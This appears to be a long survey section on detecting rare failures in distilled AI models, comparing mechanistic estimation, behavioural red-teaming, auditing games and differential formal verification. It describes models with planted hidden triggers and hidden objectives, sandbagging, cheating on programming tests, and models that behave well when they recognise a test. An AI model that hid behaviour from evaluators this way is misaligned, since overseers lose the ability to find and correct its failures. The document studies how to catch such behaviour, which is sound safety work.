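Suppose the two outputs have the same mean, each has a variance of 0.23, and their covariance is 0.20. The average squared difference between them is then 0.23 + 0.23 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.06. The program can calculate how this number changes with each of the student's weights, so gradient descent can reduce it without using any training examples. The researchers call this method mechanistic distillation.

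They used a random teacher of width 16 and a student of width 8, each with four hidden layers, and trained the student for 256 steps. For comparison, they trained another student in the ordinary way, with 36 random inputs per step, which took a similar amount of computation. Mechanistic distillation worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

The researchers suggest two possible reasons. The accuracy guarantees apply to random networks, and the student becomes less random as it trains. The calculation also has a consistent bias, so its errors may accumulate over many steps, whereas the random errors of ordinary training partly cancel out.

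The experiment measures the average difference between teacher and student, which can be tiny even if the student fails badly on rare inputs. To estimate the chance of a departure, developers would have to calculate how often the difference exceeds a tolerance. The earlier test already calculated how often an output exceeds a threshold, but Wu and colleagues did not do the same for the difference between teacher and student.

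If that worked, training could account for a failure that never appears in the training data. Suppose a wrong payment has a loss of 100 million and the student makes one such payment per 100 million documents. These failures add 1 to the average loss, but training on a million random documents would almost certainly miss them. A good mechanistic estimate would include their contribution to the loss at every training step.

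### The matching sampling principle

The Center hopes more broadly that a calculation from a network's internals can always do at least as well as testing the network on random inputs, a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Wu and colleagues state it for any estimation procedure, provided the calculation can use the history of how training produced the weights. The intuition is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking blindly. They acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of their strategies, without having them play.

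Even if the principle is true, matching the accuracy of random sampling wouldn't be enough for rare departures. With a million samples, the typical error in estimating a probability of 10⁻⁸ is about 10⁻⁷. Always guessing zero is useless, yet its error is only 10⁻⁸. Developers need a method that remains accurate where sampling fails. The results on random networks show that this is possible, at least down to probabilities about 100 times below the sampling limit.

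The more serious doubt is whether this extends to trained networks. In a random network, a neuron's inputs are mostly unrelated, which keeps the higher cumulants small. Training can create neurons whose inputs are closely related, such as a neuron that detects an invoice dated 2030 with a new bank account. Treating these inputs as nearly independent could give a badly wrong estimate of how often the neuron is active.

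Wu and colleagues propose splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected because it reduces the loss, and a random part that existing methods can handle, but they leave the details to future work. The Center has not yet matched sampling on a trained model with only 432 parameters, while the random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers have about 330,000. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from what training does to the weights than from the size of the network.

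Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for deliberately chosen weights will probably need information about the weights' training history. Developers who distil a student can record how its weights changed, but they often start from a model that somebody else trained. If that person planted a trigger, the developers will lack a record of how it was done.

A separate problem is that real invoices follow no known formula. Cumulant propagation began with Gaussian numbers, and Wu and Hilton used independently drawn tokens. How often an invoice dated 2030 will name a new bank account depends on companies and their suppliers, so nobody can calculate it from the student's weights. Wu and Hilton suggest using a generator's output as the input distribution. Developers would then have to analyse the generator together with the student and the learned overseer. They would also have to trust the generator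 to produce rare combinations about as often as they really occur, which is hard to check because there are so few examples.

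## Comparison with behavioural red-teaming

Unlike most of the methods described so far, behavioural red-teaming does not need the student's weights, activations or gradients. Testers, who may be people or other AI systems, give a model inputs that might make it misbehave, look at what it does, and report the failures.

### What output-only search does well

Output-only search doesn't require access to the weights, so an outside auditor can test a student through the same interface its customers use. It also works when the overseer is a person, whose judgements have no gradient.

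Behavioural red-teaming finds actual inputs on which the student fails. If a tester writes a forged invoice that the student pays, the overseer can read it and confirm the failure within minutes, and the developers can train on it. White-box methods often produce only a clue, such as a suspicious feature, and somebody still has to use it to find an input that makes the student fail.

Output-only search can also cover a whole agent, a model that takes many steps using tools such as email or payment software. Suppose the program that scans paper invoices sometimes misreads a digit in an account number. The student then approves a payment to the wrong account, although its answer was right for the text it received. The student's weights contain no trace of this fault, but a test of the complete system could expose it.

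The main weakness of behavioural red-teaming is that testers have to trigger a failure to learn about it, and random tests will almost never trigger a very rare one. Testers therefore need some way to direct the search, or to infer rare failures from more common results.

### Disagreements with a compressed copy

Differential testing means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and looking for different outputs. Engineers use it on neural networks they have compressed, by deleting weights or storing them with fewer bits, to run on cheaper hardware. The original network acts as the overseer and the compressed copy as the student.

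*TensorFuzz* (2018) shows that an ordinary test set may reveal little about such a copy. A handwritten-digit classifier using 32-bit numbers agreed with its 16-bit copy on all 10,000 standard test images. A guided search then slightly altered some of those images and found disagreements for about 70% of the images it tried. The same number of random alterations produced no new disagreements. TensorFuzz isn't strictly output-only, because it uses activations to decide which altered images to keep.

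DiffChaser (2019) and DFLARE (2021) need only the networks' outputs. DiffChaser evolves altered images and favours those for which a network scores different answers almost equally, since similar networks are most likely to differ there. DFLARE repeatedly alters a single image and favours the kinds of alteration that have recently increased the difference between the two networks' outputs.

*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* compared DFLARE and DiffChaser on 13 compressed copies of one image classifier. DFLARE found a disagreement between copy and original from every starting image, and DiffChaser did so from 86.3% of them. On one copy, with 500 starting images, DFLARE needed 8.9 minutes and 73,320 queries, while DiffChaser needed 6.1 hours and about 2.4 million queries. *DiverGet* (2022), a later tool, found more disagreements than DiffChaser,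 but which of the two found its first disagreement faster depended on the network.

Most starting images had one of these disagreements nearby, so they are not rare in the relevant sense. The searches are also practical only because the overseer is a network, which can process tens of thousands of queries in minutes.

An output-only search also relies on the outputs changing gradually as the inputs get closer to the trigger. The invoice student's trigger has two conditions, and meeting only one of them doesn't change the output, so the search can't detect partial progress.

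### Redwood's injury experiment

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues tried to make a language model extremely reliable at one narrow judgement. A generator added one sentence to three-sentence story extracts, and a classifier with 304 million parameters was meant to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Human contractors decided what counted as an injury, so they acted as the overseer of the classifier, which was the student. A dangerous departure was a continuation with an injury that the classifier accepted.

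The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways and trained it on the results. Contractors first wrote about 1,500 adversarial examples by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased such examples to produce about 12,500 more. Finally, contractors wrote about 4,900 using a rewriting tool.

The tool highlighted the tokens most likely to affect the classifier's verdict. When a contractor clicked on a token, it offered plausible replacements, ordered by how much each would lower the injury score. The highlighting used the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each token's embedding, so the method was not purely behavioural red-teaming. Ranking the replacements required only the classifier's outputs. The researchers didn't measure how much the highlighting and the replacements each helped, so the experiment can't show what the gradients contributed.

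The table shows the average time contractors needed to find one failure.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Directed search was far more efficient than random testing. On 100,033 random story snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the original classifier missed two injuries. At that rate, a tester labelling random snippets would need about 50,000 to find one failure, whereas a contractor using the tool found one in 13 minutes.

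Adversarial training doubled the time needed to find a failure with the tool, from 13 to 26 minutes, but critics thought this was a small gain. They had hoped for an increase of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could no longer find a failure. Another 13 minutes would hardly hinder a determined attacker. The final classifier also missed two injuries in the random test, the same number as the original.

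Ziegler largely came to share this view. Writing as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, he said the project had fallen well short of its aim and the original announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes using the tool to build a continuation that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

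Even the doubling may exaggerate the improvement. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style and give higher injury scores to anything similar. Many contractors reused a few simple tactics, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. The contractors were also told to push the injury score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few of the worst ones.

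The failures were also mostly benign, in that a small model may miss an injury because it misunderstands the sentence. Ziegler concluded that later experiments should use tasks where a model needs skill to cause a catastrophe, so that the failures would be closer to malign ones. He didn't think the results showed that adversarial training can't work, because the project had made several avoidable mistakes.

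### Extrapolating from the worst results

A search can show that a failure exists without showing how often it will occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of a large deployment from a much smaller test. They begin with each query's "elicitation probability" p, the chance that a single run produces the bad behaviour. A query that has never failed in testing may still have a p of one in a million.

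Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each query's p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the proportion of queries that reach it.
3. Extend the line to the much smaller proportions that matter in deployment.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of 10⁻⁸, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On a straight line, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a p of about 3 in 100,000, and the worst of a million about 3 in 1,000.

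Statistical theory gives some reason to expect a straight line on this scale. The extreme values of many distributions follow one of three general patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line. The method needs either the probabilities of the student's output tokens or a great many repeated runs, but it does not need the student's weights.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten. About a third of all predictions were too low.

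In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a program can calculate in a single pass. A model could word the same instructions in many other ways, so p understates the danger. In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times on each query and counted any answer that contained a key term. The predictions were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but this experiment could measure only fairly common failures.

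The extrapolation reached roughly a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested, and it assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show mathematically that the method usually overestimates the risk, which is the safer error. But it can underestimate it when the sample misses a rare group of inputs on which the model often fails.

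A hidden trigger creates such a group. If one document in a million is dated 2030, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including one. A line fitted to the other documents gives no information about what the student does on documents dated 2030, even if it fits them well.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried to solve this by training models whose failures are easier to predict. They split a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that simulated deployment, and penalised the model when results on the test set poorly predicted results on the larger set. The penalty alone often made models more predictable by making them fail more, so they blocked any change that would raise the risk of failure on a task. With this correction, forecasts improved in a password-keeping task for a language model and in a simple navigation task. But their pools contained the rare failures, and developers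 wouldn't have examples of failures caused by an unknown trigger.

### Sampling from a less aligned copy

If developers already know the input and the student rarely fails on it, they can sample answers from a modified copy of the student that fails more often. They then correct for the modification, as in importance sampling over inputs, by weighting each rejected answer by p/q, where p is the student's probability of giving that answer and q is the copy's. Difference amplification also makes rare answers common, but without this correction.

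The copy must fail more often than the student without becoming too different from it. The weight p/q of a whole answer is the product of the ratios at each token, so small differences compound. If the student gives every token in a 100-token answer 5% more probability than the copy does, the weight is about 130. A few answers with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the copy by steering the student towards harmful answers. To keep the weights stable, they can mix the copy's token probabilities with the student's, or have the copy write the first few tokens and the student finish the answer. A program searches for the combination that gives the steadiest estimates.

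On five language models, the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs. For example, 500 runs were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The researchers checked the results against 10,000 ordinary runs per query, which is too few to confirm probabilities much smaller than one in 10,000.

Their results also show that a single run per request is a poor test. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most probable next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

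Small differences in wording greatly changed the estimated chance that this model would give a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate was about one in 8 million. For the worst of 25 rewordings, none of them designed as an attack, it was 28%. An accurate estimate for one input can therefore be a very poor guide to another, and developers still have to find the inputs likely to produce harmful answers.

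Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, reach much rarer events by changing the copy's weights instead of steering its activations. They use gradient descent to make the event more likely in the copy, with a smooth score that rises as the copy gets closer to producing it. A second term in the objective penalises differences from the original model, and the program strengthens this penalty when the importance weights p/q become unstable. The training needs no examples of the event, which helps when nobody has seen one.

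The tests covered more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events, in which particular tokens appear with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, even after counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, about 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of 16 of the true value.

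The researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, which makes the test unusually trustworthy. But a token appearing is a much simpler event than a harmful payment, and developers would need a smooth score for the payment too.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) approaches the rare event through a series of more common ones, as Parulekar and Liu's staged method does. For jailbreaks, it measures progress with the internal activations of a separate safety model, Llama Guard 3 8B, so the tested model could remain a black box. But the activations have to separate safe cases from failures, and the method learns that separation from labelled examples of both.

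| Method | Access to the tested model | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Output probabilities or repeated runs | Up to roughly 1,000 times the number of queries tested | 86% within a factor of ten, from 900 queries to 90,000 |
| Angell and colleagues | Weights | Around 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights | Down to 10⁻⁹ | Over 800 times less computation below 10⁻⁷ |
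| Wang and colleagues | Outputs, plus a separate model's activations | Jailbreak attempts making up at least one in 1,000 queries | 2.6% average error, against reference values uncertain by about 28% |

The methods with the largest savings need the student's weights, even though they measure only its behaviour. All four methods also require developers to define failure in advance.

### Audits with different levels of access

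The evidence so far comes from separate experiments on different problems. Auditing games compare levels of access more directly. One group plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and others try to discover it.

In a 2025 audit, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the systems that rate its answers, and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is limited evidence for the advantage of white-box access, because the successful teams could also search the training data, and one team's failure is very little evidence about how other outside auditors would do.

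In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so they could repeat the audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests, and false citations. They made four versions of the model with each behaviour, 56 in total.

Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents describing a model with that behaviour. The researchers then used either a milder or a stronger form of training to stop each version from confessing.

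Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, acted as the investigator. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

The best tools were black-box. One had the target continue raw text, another had it write the user's next message, and a third supplied the opening words of its answer. These worked well only when a helper model wrote varied prompts and collected the results.

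| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplying the answer's opening, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

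On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, they reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the best tool of any kind improved on chat by only 2.1 points.

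A white-box tool clearly helped in one case. With chat alone, the investigator identified a model's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator noticed features related to regulation, asked about them, and succeeded in eight runs. But with two of the black-box tools with helpers, the investigator succeeded in 15.

Black-box tools had an even larger advantage in the case closest to a hidden trigger, a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped, but when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tried different employers and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with milder training.

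This probably worked because the target was reproducing its training data, much as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' method for recovering planted triggers. A distilled student that goes wrong on an input unlike anything in its training may have no such data to reproduce. The tools also require removing the chat format or writing the start of the model's answer, which most chat products don't let users do.

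The results partly measure the investigator's skill. In two thirds of the runs that offered the text-completion tool without a helper, the investigator never used it. On a model that cheated at programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and think it may narrow as investigators improve. A stronger investigator might get more from white-box tools, though it would probably also write better prompts.

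These findings appear to conflict with those of Minder and colleagues, whose agent did far better with activation differences than with chat alone. This may be because they compared each model with its original version, whereas AuditBench's white-box tools examined a single model. Developers who distil a student usually have the model it started from, so AuditBench may understate what they could learn. But the starting model may help little after distillation, because varied training data weakens the traces that training leaves in activation differences.

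Black-box access has also failed in other audits. In a 2025 game described in AuditBench's review of earlier work, auditors could not identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests using black-box access alone. Together, these results don't show that one kind of access is best for every hidden behaviour.

None of these audits tested a departure as rare as one in 10⁸. Many of AuditBench's planted behaviours appeared in ordinary conversation, and an investigator could succeed by naming the behaviour without finding its trigger. The experiments therefore show which tools help an investigator suspect the right behaviour, but finding a rare failure also requires finding an input that triggers it.

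### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with this ability may behave well in tests and differently in deployment. Being in deployment is then the worst kind of trigger for a tester who sees only the model's outputs, because testing prevents the behaviour the tester is looking for.

Suppose the invoice student recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but otherwise pays wrongly on one document in 1,000. Its expected failure rate in testing is then one in 100,000. There is a 37% chance that 100,000 tests contain no failures, in which case the usual formula gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000. The true rate in deployment is one in 1,000, over 30 times that bound.

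More tests of the same kind don't solve the problem. Extrapolating from the worst test scores also fails, because the student mostly behaves well during tests. Sampling from a less aligned copy can give the right probability of a departure on a test prompt and still provide no information about real prompts.

Testers can make it harder for the student to recognise a test by replaying real documents from deployment. If the student sees exactly the same text, it can't distinguish the replay from the original, so its answer to a single document should be the same. Replay is much harder for an agent that acts over many steps, because testers have to imitate the replies to its emails and the bank records of its payments, and either may contain a detail that reveals the test.

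Constructed inputs have a similar weakness, because the student might treat garbled text from a gradient search as a sign of a test and therefore behave well. A search aimed directly at harmful output should in principle avoid such inputs, but only if its score rises as an input starts to look more like real use.

Internal access may help more here than with other triggers. To behave differently in tests, the student has to distinguish them from real inputs, which should leave some trace in its activations. Developers can also train a probe on their own tests and recorded deployment traffic, whereas they have no such examples for a trigger they know nothing about. But the probe might learn only that tests tend to be shorter or neater than real documents, so developers would have to match the two sets carefully.

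Developers who find such a signal can try to suppress it. In 2025, Hua and others steered a model that had learned to recognise evaluations so that it acted as if it were deployed. Developers could then red-team the steered student to see what it does when it no longer treats its inputs as a test.

Steering can also create behaviour that the unmodified student doesn't have. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults that nobody had planted, and the investigator wasted time on them. If a steered student pays a forged invoice, developers should check whether the unsteered student does the same on an input it doesn't recognise as a test.

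White-box methods that run the student on test inputs partly share this problem. If the student recognises those inputs, its activations show how it computes good behaviour, and the parts that produce bad behaviour may stay inactive. A mechanistic estimate wouldn't test the student, but it would still have to assume a distribution of inputs. If that distribution resembled the tests more than real use, the estimated rate of bad behaviour would be too low for the same reason.

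## Comparison with formal verification

Formal verification avoids the problem of students that recognise tests, because it analyses the student's weights instead of observing its behaviour. The aim is a certificate, a checkable proof that the student has no departures in a stated set of inputs. If S is the student, T the reference it should match, X the set of inputs and ε the tolerance, the certificate must establish that

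|S(x) − T(x)| ≤ ε for every x in X

If the networks have several outputs, this must hold for each of them. A rare trigger is no harder to cover than a common one. If X includes every invoice dated 2030, the certificate rules out departures on those invoices even if they make up only one document in 10⁸. But the certificate doesn't cover inputs outside X, and where the reference is wrong, a certified model can also be wrong.

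### Bounding every input at once

Nobody can run a student on every possible input, but interval bound propagation can calculate limits on its output over a whole range of inputs by doing arithmetic on ranges instead of single numbers. Given lower and upper limits for each input, it calculates limits for every neuron in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output.

The earlier invoice student whose trigger has two conditions had the disagreement score h = max(0, z), with z = 2a + 2b − 3, where a is 1 if the date is 2030 and b is 1 if the account is new. If a and b can each take any value from 0 to 1, z lies between −3 and 1, so h lies between 0 and 1. This single calculation shows that a failure may be possible, even though a gradient search has no slope to follow where the score is flat.

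The calculated limits always contain the true range, but they are often much too wide. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) gives the example of 3x − x, where x lies between −1 and 1. The true range is −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4, because it lets the two x's take different values, as in 3 × 1 − (−1) = 4. Handling negative and positive values of x separately narrows the calculated range to −3 to 3.

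Branch and bound repeats this kind of splitting until the limits are tight enough. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Calculate limits on the output. If they satisfy the property, the proof is complete.
2. If they don't, take the input that seems to violate the property and run the network on it. If the violation is real, stop and report a counterexample.
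3. If it was a false alarm, split the problem in two and return to step 1 for each half.

The program can split the range of an input, or treat a neuron's positive and negative inputs as separate cases. For the invoice student, it might split on the date first. If a = 0, z is at most −1, so h is zero and that half needs no further splitting. If a = 1, z can still reach 1, so the program splits on the account and finds the failure at a = 1, b = 1.

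Large networks are rarely this easy, because the limits are loose and most halves need splitting again. With 4,096 neurons, there are up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ (about 10¹²³³) combinations of signs, although many neurons keep the same sign throughout X. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that finding an input on which two networks choose different top answers is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

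A program that runs out of time returns "unknown". This may mean that a departure exists or that the limits are still too loose, and the developers can't tell which. It would probably return "unknown" for the student with the RSA-2048 trigger. A bad input exists, so no proof is possible, but nobody can construct that input.

### Analysing the student and teacher together

To bound the difference between two networks' outputs, a program has to account for both networks receiving the same input. Suppose a teacher computes 2·ReLU(x) and a student computes ReLU(2.01x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) and x lies between −1 and 1.

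If the program bounds each network separately, the teacher's output lies between 0 and 2 and the student's between 0 and 2.01. These bounds allow the student's output minus the teacher's to be anywhere from −2 to 2.01. But a difference of −2 would require the teacher to receive x = 1 while the student receives zero or a negative number.

Suppose the program tracks the difference itself. The teacher's output equals ReLU(2x), so before the ReLU step the two networks differ by 2.01x − 2x = 0.01x. After it, both outputs are zero when x is negative, and they still differ by 0.01x when x is positive. The difference therefore lies between 0 and 0.01, which immediately proves a tolerance of 0.05.

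The separate analysis would eventually prove the same tolerance by splitting the range, but the program would have to cut the positive half into 50 pieces. For a network with five inputs that each needed 50 pieces, it would have to check over 300 million combinations.

Differential verification tracks the difference through every layer. If h_S and h_T are the activations entering a layer, W_S and W_T the two weight matrices, and b_S and b_T the constants that each network adds, the difference after the multiplication is

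z_S − z_T = (W_S − W_T)h_T + W_S(h_S − h_T) + (b_S − b_T)

The first and last terms are the difference this layer adds, and the middle term is the difference carried over from earlier layers. If the weights are nearly the same, all three terms start small. The program still has to approximate each ReLU's effect, but it approximates a small difference instead of two large values.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) introduced an early tool of this kind, ReluDiff. They first tried to prove, using two leading single-network verifiers, that a network gives the same outputs as an identical copy of itself. One verifier ran out of time after several hours and the other could not have succeeded however long it ran, while ReluDiff completed the proof in less than a second. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives a similar example, in which analyzing two identical networks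 separately allows their outputs to differ by anything from −1 to 1, while analyzing them jointly shows that the difference is exactly zero.

NeuroDiff, the successor to ReluDiff, bounds the difference after each ReLU with linear functions instead of constants. It also represents some of the uncertain differences as variables, so they can partly cancel in later layers. Paulsen and Wang compared the methods on a tiny two-input network and a copy with weights rounded to whole numbers.

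| Method | Limits on the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate analysis | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff | −1.65 to 1.18 |

VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, represents each neuron's value as a central number plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. When VeryDiff subtracts one network's values from the other's, any unknown that affects both equally cancels out. On a set of handwritten-digit problems, VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many cases with this joint analysis as without it.

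VeryDiff also proved twice as many of these cases as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier (352 against 175). But α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples (110 against 62), which Teuber and colleagues suspect is because it also runs adversarial attacks. Gradient search is therefore useful in verification, since finding a real departure ends the attempt at a proof.

### What differential verification can handle

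The largest network tested with these three tools recognises handwritten digits and has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 4 million weights. Paulsen and colleagues compared it with a copy that stored its weights in 16 bits instead of 32, and allowed 30 minutes for each proof.

One test of ReluDiff used 100 images and let every pixel become up to 3 grey levels lighter or darker, on a scale of 0 to 255. ReluDiff proved that the two networks stayed within the tolerance for 22 of the images. On a smaller network, with two layers of 512 neurons, it proved this for all 100. NeuroDiff extended the range on the larger network to about 6 grey levels. In another test, 27 randomly chosen pixels could take any value while the others stayed fixed, and NeuroDiff succeeded for 83 of 100 images.

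A set of inputs can be very large and still leave out the unusual ones. A range of 6 grey levels covers more than 10⁶⁰⁰ different images, far more than anyone could test, but they all look almost exactly like the original. If the trigger were a white square in the corner, the set would contain no images with the trigger unless the original already had one.

The input set X can be more meaningful when the networks have few inputs. ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark, is a group of 45 small networks used to advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, so X can be a range of flight situations. ReluDiff proved 123 of 142 such problems with a tolerance of 0.05, on outputs that range from −0.5 to 0.5.

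More recent work has mostly extended verification to new uses rather than to much larger networks. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to compare a network with a version that replaces its activation functions with polynomials. Fukuda and colleagues tested their method on 817 problems, including some with small photographs and traffic signs, but it compares two runs of a single network on slightly different inputs rather than two networks. By comparison, the larger language model on which Yang and colleagues estimated rare events has 2.6 billion parameters, about 650 times as many as the largest digit network.

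The tests of ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff always compared a network with a compressed copy of itself, sometimes trained further. A student distilled from its teacher's answers usually has different weights, and often a different number of layers. The weight difference W_S − W_T is then large or meaningless, and joint analysis loses its main advantage.

Even compression can cause problems for verification. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the original network's proof to verify its compressed copy, and reports that this works better for quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, than for pruning, which deletes weights. Developers could use such tools to check that quantizing a finished student did no harm, but this would not verify the distillation itself.

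### Proving the same decision

Small numerical differences matter less than different decisions, so developers might prefer to prove that the student and teacher always give the same top answer. Teuber and colleagues found that joint analysis doesn't help with this proof and even slows it down. When the teacher's top two answers score almost the same, a tiny difference in the student's scores can change which comes first, so a limit on the difference rules out very few disagreements.

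One suggestion is to prove agreement only on inputs where the teacher gives its top answer a probability of at least δ. The teacher's raw score for that answer then exceeds every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 0.9, this minimum gap is about 2.2. If each of the student's raw scores is within 1 of the teacher's, the gap can shrink by at most 2, so the student must choose the same answer.

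With this property, VeryDiff completed 77 proofs on small networks that classify particle jets, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. The input sets covered large parts of the input space rather than the neighbourhood of one example. But such a certificate leaves out every input on which the teacher (here, the overseer) is unsure. It would not cover the earlier invoice that the overseer would hold with a probability of 51%, although the company might lose money on that invoice.

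The same reasoning can extend a guarantee from one network to another. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves that a simplified network keeps a safe margin between its top score and the others, then transfers the result to the original. If no score differs by more than τ between the two networks, and the top score in one leads the others by more than 2τ, both give the same answer. Developers could in principle transfer a guarantee in the opposite direction, from a slow network they trust to a fast student.

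Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, weaken the requirement differently, by proving only that at least a proportion γ of inputs stay within the tolerance. They object that an ordinary certificate fails if there is a single bad input, however rare. Their tool can also compare a network with a copy that has had some neurons removed, by putting zeros in their place.

The proved bounds can be very loose. In the paper's illustrative example, x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, the difference between the networks lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. SimCert's inequality proves that at least 23.6% of inputs are within the tolerance, compared with 13.9% for an older method. A direct calculation from the same two lines gives at least 78%. To rule out departures on more than one input in 10⁸, a proof would have to show that at least 99.999999% of inputs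 are within the tolerance. Developers who only need the probability of a departure can also use the estimates described earlier, which come without a guarantee.

### The overseer as a specification

All these tools need the weights of the reference network. A person has no weights, so nobody can write down the property to prove when the overseer includes a person. Christiano thinks this looks harder to fix than the size of the networks, since developers can at least train a student to be easy to verify and aim for a property that it satisfies by a wide margin. He suggests three ways to address the missing specification but considers none sufficient alone.

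One option is to verify the distilled model against a slow, careful learned model of the overseer. This would turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one, but any mistakes in the learned overseer would be treated as correct in the proof.

Another approach is to verify each step of amplification. Suppose the developers have a trusted model of H, the person who breaks up questions and combines the answers, and a trusted first student. Together these form a trusted model of the next overseer. The developers can verify the next student against it, then repeat the process for later students. Only the first step needs a specification from somewhere else. Christiano suggests making that step easier by limiting it to a narrow range of questions, using a weaker model, or replacing the person with a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules.

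Errors may still build up between rounds. Suppose an overseer adds ten subanswers, and each proof allows a tolerance of 0.01. The first student is within 0.01 of the right answer, so the next overseer is within 0.1, the second student within 0.11, and the third student within 1.11. The reference also becomes large, because it contains the model of H and ten copies of the previous student, and the program has to carry its bounds through all of them.

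Christiano's remaining suggestion does not need an exact specification. It starts from the fact that an adversary and a proof are opposites. An adversary looks for one bad input, while the most basic proof lists every input and shows that each is safe. Such a list would be impossibly long. Practical proofs are shorter because they rule out a broader class of attacks, including some that no real input could produce.

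Analyzing 2·ReLU(x) and ReLU(2.01x) separately in effect allows an adversary to give the teacher x = 1 and the student x = 0. If even this adversary couldn't exceed the tolerance, no input given to both models could either. Letting the inputs differ makes the proof simple, but it also makes the proof fail at a tolerance of 0.05.

Developers could therefore choose a broader class of attacks, extend the overseer's judgement of catastrophes to cover them, and train an adversary to find a catastrophe among them. This is the idea behind the pseudo-inputs in relaxed adversarial training. If the adversary fails, the developers have statistical evidence instead of a traditional certificate, because a stronger adversary might have succeeded.

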